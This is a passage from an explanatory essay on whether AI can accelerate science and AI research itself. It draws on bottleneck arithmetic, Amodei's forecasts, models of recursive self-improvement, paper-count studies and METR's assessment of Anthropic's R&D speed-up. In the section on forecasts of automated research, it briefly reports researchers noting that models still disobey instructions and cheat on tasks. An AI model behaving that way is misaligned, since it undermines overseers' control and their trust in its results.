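- nothing can break the laws of physics

He doubts that AI could achieve 100 years of progress in a single year, because many experiments build on earlier ones and too many would have to work the first time.

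A tenfold speed-up is close to the worked model's maximum of 12.5. The match is a coincidence, since the model's numbers are invented, but it shows how ambitious a tenfold speed-up is. Nearly every idea would have to succeed unless tests became shorter or more numerous. He expects AI to help with testing as well, by inventing experiments on cells that replace slower ones on animals and by running many projects in parallel.

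Amodei also thinks better drugs would shorten clinical trials, many of which are long because the drugs barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. But a smaller trial still has to last long enough for the effect to appear, which could take decades for a drug against ageing. He hopes trials could use measurable signs of ageing in place of the final outcome.

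### Bottlenecks and robots

According to Agrawal and his co-authors, the economist Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add at most 0.9% to GDP over ten years. He leaves out the possibility that AI will change how science works, because he thinks large advances of that kind are unlikely within the decade. His estimate is therefore not evidence against faster science, although it is often cited that way.

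The economist Chad Jones calculates that automating all cognitive labour, which accounts for about a third of GDP, would raise output by only 50%. The formula for the slowest stage gives the same answer. If two-thirds of the work stays as slow as before, the whole process can become at most 1 / (2/3) = 1.5 times as fast. Jones and Christopher Tonetti modelled gradual automation and found output only 4% higher after 20 years than it would otherwise have been, and 19% higher after 40. Jones has also considered a scenario in which machines innovate for themselves and growth reaches 10% a year. These results are compatible because they assume that AI takes over different amounts of the work.

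The optimists reply that AI will automate the experiments too. Amodei imagines a "virtual biologist" that controls laboratory robots or tells people which experiments to run. Hassabis has said AI could cut the time needed to design a drug from about ten years to months or even weeks.

Robots can shorten only part of a test. Suppose that, of the 4 units of time a test takes in the worked model, 1 is handling and 3 are waiting for cells to grow. If ideas take no time, the success rate doubles and robots do the handling instantly, a success takes 3 / 0.2 = 15 units. That is 3.3 times faster than the original 50, compared with 2.5 times faster without robots. A much larger gain would require avoiding the wait, for example with an accurate simulation of the cells. Amodei expects AI to find such ways around its bottlenecks over time, and nobody can rule this out in advance. But building a simulation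 that scientists can trust also takes experiments.

### When AI improves AI research

AI research is a special case because the AI it produces can help with the next round of research. Coding agents can already write and edit whole files, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Many tests are quick because researchers can run the new code, but experiments with large models need a lot of computing power.

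A higher success rate for ideas would probably help here too. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, 82 improvements made training 33 times faster, an average of about 4% each. The Decoder reports that two of the most active contributors, whom METR interviewed, had spent most of their time on ideas that didn't work. Six AI models, with up to $10,000 each to spend, made only small contributions.

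Whether such help could lead to runaway progress depends on how strong the feedback is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from algorithmic efficiency, *A*. If *A* doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same capability. A higher *A* makes AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster, but it can also make the remaining improvements harder to find.

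They measure each link by its elasticity, which is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates without any growth in computing power or human researchers if

*E* = *d* + (*r* × *c*) > 1

Here *d* is the direct effect of *A* on the rate of improvement, *r* is the effect of capability on the rate of improvement, and *c* is the effect of *A* on capability. The threshold is 1 because growth is measured relative to *A*, so if *A* doubles, the rate of improvement must more than double for the percentage growth rate to rise. With *E* = 1.2, each doubling raises the growth rate by about 15%. With *E* = 0.8, each doubling lowers it by about 13%, even though AI is helping.

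Cunningham and colleagues measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculated that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration only if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%. In a survey, Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is about 9% per point over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Meeting the 15% threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. The feedback therefore does not seem strong enough yet, though Cunningham and colleagues think it is getting stronger.

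The margin is less secure than these figures suggest:

- People probably overestimate how much AI helps them, so the true figure could be well below 9%.
- The gain was probably not spread evenly. If all of it came in the last 8 points, it would be about 19% per point, above the threshold.
- The 15% threshold assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Another estimate that they cite is a tenfold increase, which would lower the threshold to about 7%.

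METR (2026), where two of the team work, calls the calculation "very loose" and says it can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls by only about half, and progress then depends on the process that AI couldn't improve. Cunningham and his co-authors call this brief acceleration a growth spurt. They also think AI is likely to accelerate first where answers are easy to check, such as in software and mathematics. Laboratory sciences might benefit much less, at least until progress spreads to other abilities.

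### If creativity stops at recombination

If AI becomes excellent at combining known ideas but never learns to invent new concepts or change the rules of a field, it could still, in the worked model, cut the time spent generating ideas to zero and double the success rate. Research would then go 2.5 times faster, but people would have to open new fields. If the success rate fell by 7% a year, as research productivity in chips has, the doubling would disappear in about ten years. The decline could be much slower in fields where few people have looked for combinations.

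Amodei's forecast could still partly hold if AI only sped up discoveries that recombine existing knowledge. Gene editing with CRISPR came from finding a new use for a known bacterial system, and he argues that many discoveries are waiting for someone to connect existing knowledge. Other advances on his list, such as the germ theory of disease, needed a new concept. Suppose half of major discoveries are recombinations and AI makes them ten times as fast, but doesn't speed up the rest. If the two kinds are independent, the number of discoveries per year rises to 5.5 times its previous level. If every advance needs both kinds in sequence, and they used to take equally long, the speed-up is only 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times.

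The forecast by Agrawal and his co-authors would hardly change, because they already assume that AI searches through combinations while people supply the judgment. Forecasts based on how slow experiments are would also change little, since better concepts don't make cells grow faster. Robots would still shorten tests in existing fields, but people would have to invent most of the new kinds of experiment.

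AI research would probably have a burst of rapid progress. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, and note that many observers think agents only take the low-hanging fruit. If agents never got beyond these easy improvements, each new model would make them quickly and leave the rest to people. One exception would be if a recombination of existing ideas happened to produce an algorithm that learns from very few examples. Cunningham and his co-authors think a narrow system could find such an algorithm while trying to raise a benchmark score, and that this could quickly lead to broader progress.

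## What has been measured about the pace of science so far

Researchers have measured AI's effect on science mainly by counting papers and citations, which are a poor guide to the pace of discovery. AI companies have more direct measurements, but these cover only the companies' own research, and outsiders can check little of the data. Nobody has measured how much of any speed-up comes from more creative models or from larger ones.

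### Papers and citations

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), published in final form in *Nature* in 2026, is the largest study. It analysed 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. The researchers used a small language model to classify each paper, from its title and abstract, by whether the work had used AI. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total, and its classifications agreed well with experts' on a sample.

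Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received almost five times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI led their first project 1.37 years earlier on average.

These differences don't show that AI made anyone more productive, and Hao and colleagues say they cannot fully establish cause. Scientists with more money or better students may have adopted AI sooner. Their analysis of careers also counts a scientist as an AI user after at least one AI paper, and people who publish a lot have more chances to reach that threshold. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, about 2% of scientists with three papers would count as AI users, compared with 53% of scientists with 100 papers. AI users would then look much more productive even if AI had no effect. The advantage remained when Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar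 early careers. That comparison should reduce the problem but may not remove it.

The study also mostly covers older technology. Common methods in these papers include support vector machines, which sort data into categories, and neural networks that analyse images. Papers since 2023 show a similar pattern, but Hao and colleagues call those results preliminary. The study excludes mathematics and computer science, where language models have had their clearest successes. Its figures are therefore better evidence about AI as a tool for analysing data than as a source of ideas.

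### A narrower range of topics

Hao and colleagues also asked whether AI changes what scientists study. They used software to place each paper in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together, then measured how widely random batches of AI papers and of other papers were spread. The median spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers. It was smaller in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

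One study found that papers using AI are more similar to one another than other papers are, and concluded that AI use shrinks the range of topics scientists study. But papers that share a method tend to use the same words, so AI papers would probably be somewhat more similar by this measure even if their subjects were just as varied. And since AI papers are less than 1% of the total, the range of science as a whole may hardly have changed.

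The evidence from citations is more convincing. Papers that cite the same AI paper cite one another 22% less often than papers that cite the same non-AI paper. Some papers that share a source but don't cite each other are extremely similar, which suggests teams are repeating one another's work without knowing it. Hao and colleagues found that AI use was concentrated where data were plentiful, and that a topic's popularity and its priority for funders made almost no difference to where AI was used.

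A later study, *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026), reports that research using AI tends to be more novel, both in how it combines existing knowledge and in the objects it studies. It also receives more citations in the short and long term. These findings are compatible with the narrowing. If 50 teams apply a new method to 50 proteins from the same database, each paper contains a new combination even though the papers together cover a narrow range of subjects.

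The benefits depended on how researchers used AI. Work that adapted AI to a particular field did well on citations and on the novelty of its subjects, and the study suggests that such work "transforms the conceptual grammar" of the field. If so, people using AI achieved transformational creativity. But counting new subjects and citations can't show that a field's rules have changed, and the study describes its creativity measures as indirect.

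### Whether more papers means more knowledge

In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI may hold science back. According to the summary in *How AI could slow scientific progress*, they start from a "production-progress paradox", in which the numbers of papers and researchers grow exponentially but breakthroughs do not keep pace. Universities reward scientists for publishing, so a tool that makes papers easier to produce could widen the gap. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about errors, because many scientists already write poor software.

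Persuasion's *The real reason science is broken* makes a similar case and cites research on more than 2,000 college admissions essays. Each additional essay by a person added more new ideas than one by AI, and the difference grew as the researchers analysed more essays. The result fits the evidence that language models give similar answers to one another. It may not apply to research papers, since two papers in the same style can still report different experiments.

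A fall in breakthroughs per paper would not by itself mean that science had slowed. If AI doubled the number of papers and raised the number of breakthroughs by 20%, breakthroughs per paper would fall by 40%, but science would be moving faster. AI would slow science down only if the extra papers did some harm.

AI could slow a field by using up its readers' time. Suppose a field publishes 1,000 papers a year, 10 of them important, and its members have time to read 500. If they choose at random, they will find 5 important papers on average. Now suppose AI doubles the number of papers to 2,000 and raises the number of important ones to 12. The same readers will find only 3 on average. Scientists don't choose at random, so the outcome depends on how well journals, colleagues and software pick out the good papers.

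Mathematics may soon test this. If two referees each spent 50 hours on every paper in OpenAI's October release, which has roughly 700, the work would take about 70,000 hours, or almost 40 years for one person working full time. Computer-checked proofs would save some of this work, but someone must still decide whether a theorem is interesting and whether the code proves what the paper claims, which was the problem with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

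The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that their argument is about scientists who use AI under today's incentives. It applies much less to a system that solves important problems itself, as OpenAI's model did with unit distances. The higher long-term citations in *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* also suggest that research using AI is not mostly filler. However, that study can only detect AI use that leaves a trace in publication records. It largely misses scientists who use a chatbot to write more papers faster, and Narayanan and Kapoor's argument fits those scientists best.

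### Laboratory science

There is much less evidence on how far AI has shortened laboratory research. The best-studied case is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold. In *Impact of AI on Scientific Knowledge Production*, the blogger seongokryu describes an IGL study of AlphaFold that found strong effects on research productivity, but adds that slow experiments and clinical trials still limit the overall gain. AlphaFold also does a narrow job that scientists chose for it, so its success doesn't show what a more creative system would do. A paper by Aidan Toner-Rodgers on AI in materials research can't be relied on because MIT has disowned it.

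Even a large effect of AI on medicine would take years to appear. If a drug normally takes ten years from first idea to approval and AI halved that time, projects that began in 2025 would not finish until about 2030. The lack of a surge in new drugs in 2026 is therefore weak evidence against the view that AI is speeding up science.

Early success stories will be misleading for the opposite reason. Anyone looking in 2028 at finished projects that began in 2025 would see only those that took three years or less, because the slower ones would still be running. A fair study would have to follow every project from the start, including those that researchers abandon.

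Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, expects another kind of delay, similar to the "productivity paradox", in which heavy investment in computers took many years to show up in productivity statistics. Organisations may have to change how they work before they benefit. The comparison is a reason to doubt predictions of rapid change, but it also implies that the benefits may be real before anyone can measure them.

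### What AI companies report about their own research

The most data is on AI research, because companies can record what their models and staff do. Stan (2026) reports in *The window for action may close* that AI wrote a few per cent of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% by May 2026. Between March and August 2026, the share of the company's research and development that AI did with only light supervision rose from 1% to 26%. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely complete research tasks that would take its staff days.

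None of these figures measures speed. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times faster. The figures also don't show who had the ideas, since a person can decide on an experiment and have a model write all the code.

Anthropic also points to a test in which an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce the results. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had practically mastered the test 15 months later. Reproducing results is an important part of research and progress on it has been fast, but for each paper in the test, someone else had already had the idea and shown that it worked.

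In a public risk report in August, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version of the report, where the company's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also called a true figure above 2 plausible.

Companies have reason to exaggerate these figures, because high ones may impress investors, and reason to play them down, because exceeding a safety threshold may bring new obligations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold by July. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the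 public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed staff and examined internal data, including results from unreleased models. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

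*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the central result from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. If scores had previously risen by 10 points a year, for example, they would now be rising by 19.

The estimate depends on which models and methods METR used:

| Estimate | Speed-up |
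|---|---|
| Anthropic's technical report on its Haiku 5.5 model | 1.7 times |
| METR, including newer unreleased models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic staff, asked about their own productivity | about 12 times |

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

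METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of it to the use of AI, although it considers that number very uncertain. If 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 came from AI, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic's August statement was about AI's contribution, so it is closer to METR's result than the headlines suggest.

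The staff's estimate of 12 times comes from informal polls on Slack, and METR considers it very weak evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the estimate is double what staff gave for a previous model a few months earlier. Even if the estimate is accurate, the company's overall gain could be much smaller. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and didn't affect the rest, the company would progress about twice as fast overall.

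METR's result also doesn't show how creative the models are. Staff said that AI mostly helps them with their work and makes few contributions entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this will change soon. Infobae notes that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks with easily checked answers. People could still be supplying most of the important ideas while AI writes code and runs experiments.

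Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much". Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees with many of METR's conclusions but says it is hard to know exactly how much AI is speeding up the company's research.

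Other companies have published even less. In a piece titled *2027*, the personal newsletter therandomarchivist reports that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that AI was already improving the company's training and release speed, and that OpenAI rated its Astra 6.2 model "High" for AI self-improvement in November. Neither statement gives a speed-up comparable with METR's.

### Forecasts of automated research

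In September 2026, more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark, published a paper on what would happen if AI automated AI research. According to Stan, they wrote that some tentative extrapolations point to AI carrying out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) adds that the researchers expect progress to become ten times faster within about a year and a half if nothing gets in the way.

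They also list several obstacles: models still disobey instructions and cheat on tasks, data and computing power are limited, and training a large model takes at least three months. Since five weeks is much shorter than that, a tenfold speed-up would require progress that doesn't depend on training a new large model each time. Developers could perhaps achieve this through small experiments or by improving existing models.

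The extrapolation to 2028 assumes that a project lasting months is mostly a longer version of tasks that AI can already do in hours or days. This may be true of the engineering, but less obviously of deciding what to try when the original idea fails. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did badly at this.

The paper also estimates that once AI reaches expert level, one company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers. But if copies of the AI tended to propose the same few ideas, they would add much less than millions of people with different ideas. More copies would help most with running experiments and least with choosing which ones to run.

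Experts disagree about how likely such an acceleration is. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. Company staff have seen more of the evidence but also have more reason to believe in their own products.

More data may not end the disagreement. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* points out that people with different forecasts also make different assumptions about how AI research works. Someone who thinks research is mainly engineering can read a doubling of progress as the start of a rapid acceleration, while someone who thinks good ideas are the scarce part can read it as a one-time gain from automating routine work.

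### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts have shifted by years in both directions. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI fully automates programming and AI research by 2027. By January 2026 they had moved their forecast for fully autonomous programming to the early 2030s and for superintelligence to 2034, according to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*. Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, said at the time that many others had also lengthened their forecasts because AI's abilities were so uneven. Mother Jones reports that by November Kokotajlo again expected an intelligence explosion in 2027.

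Some forecasts have been too cautious. thezvi notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, well below METR's estimate for Anthropic. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration either. But if the figure of 1.4 for all developers is more accurate, Greenblatt's forecast was only slightly too low.

The most aggressive new forecasts rest on very little data. Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's figures on automated research and concluded that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and that nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report.

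Todd extrapolates from a measure that had reached only 26% by August. Companies probably first automate the tasks that are easiest to specify and check. If they automate choosing problems and recognising important results last, the share could rise quickly for another year and then stall well short of 100%.
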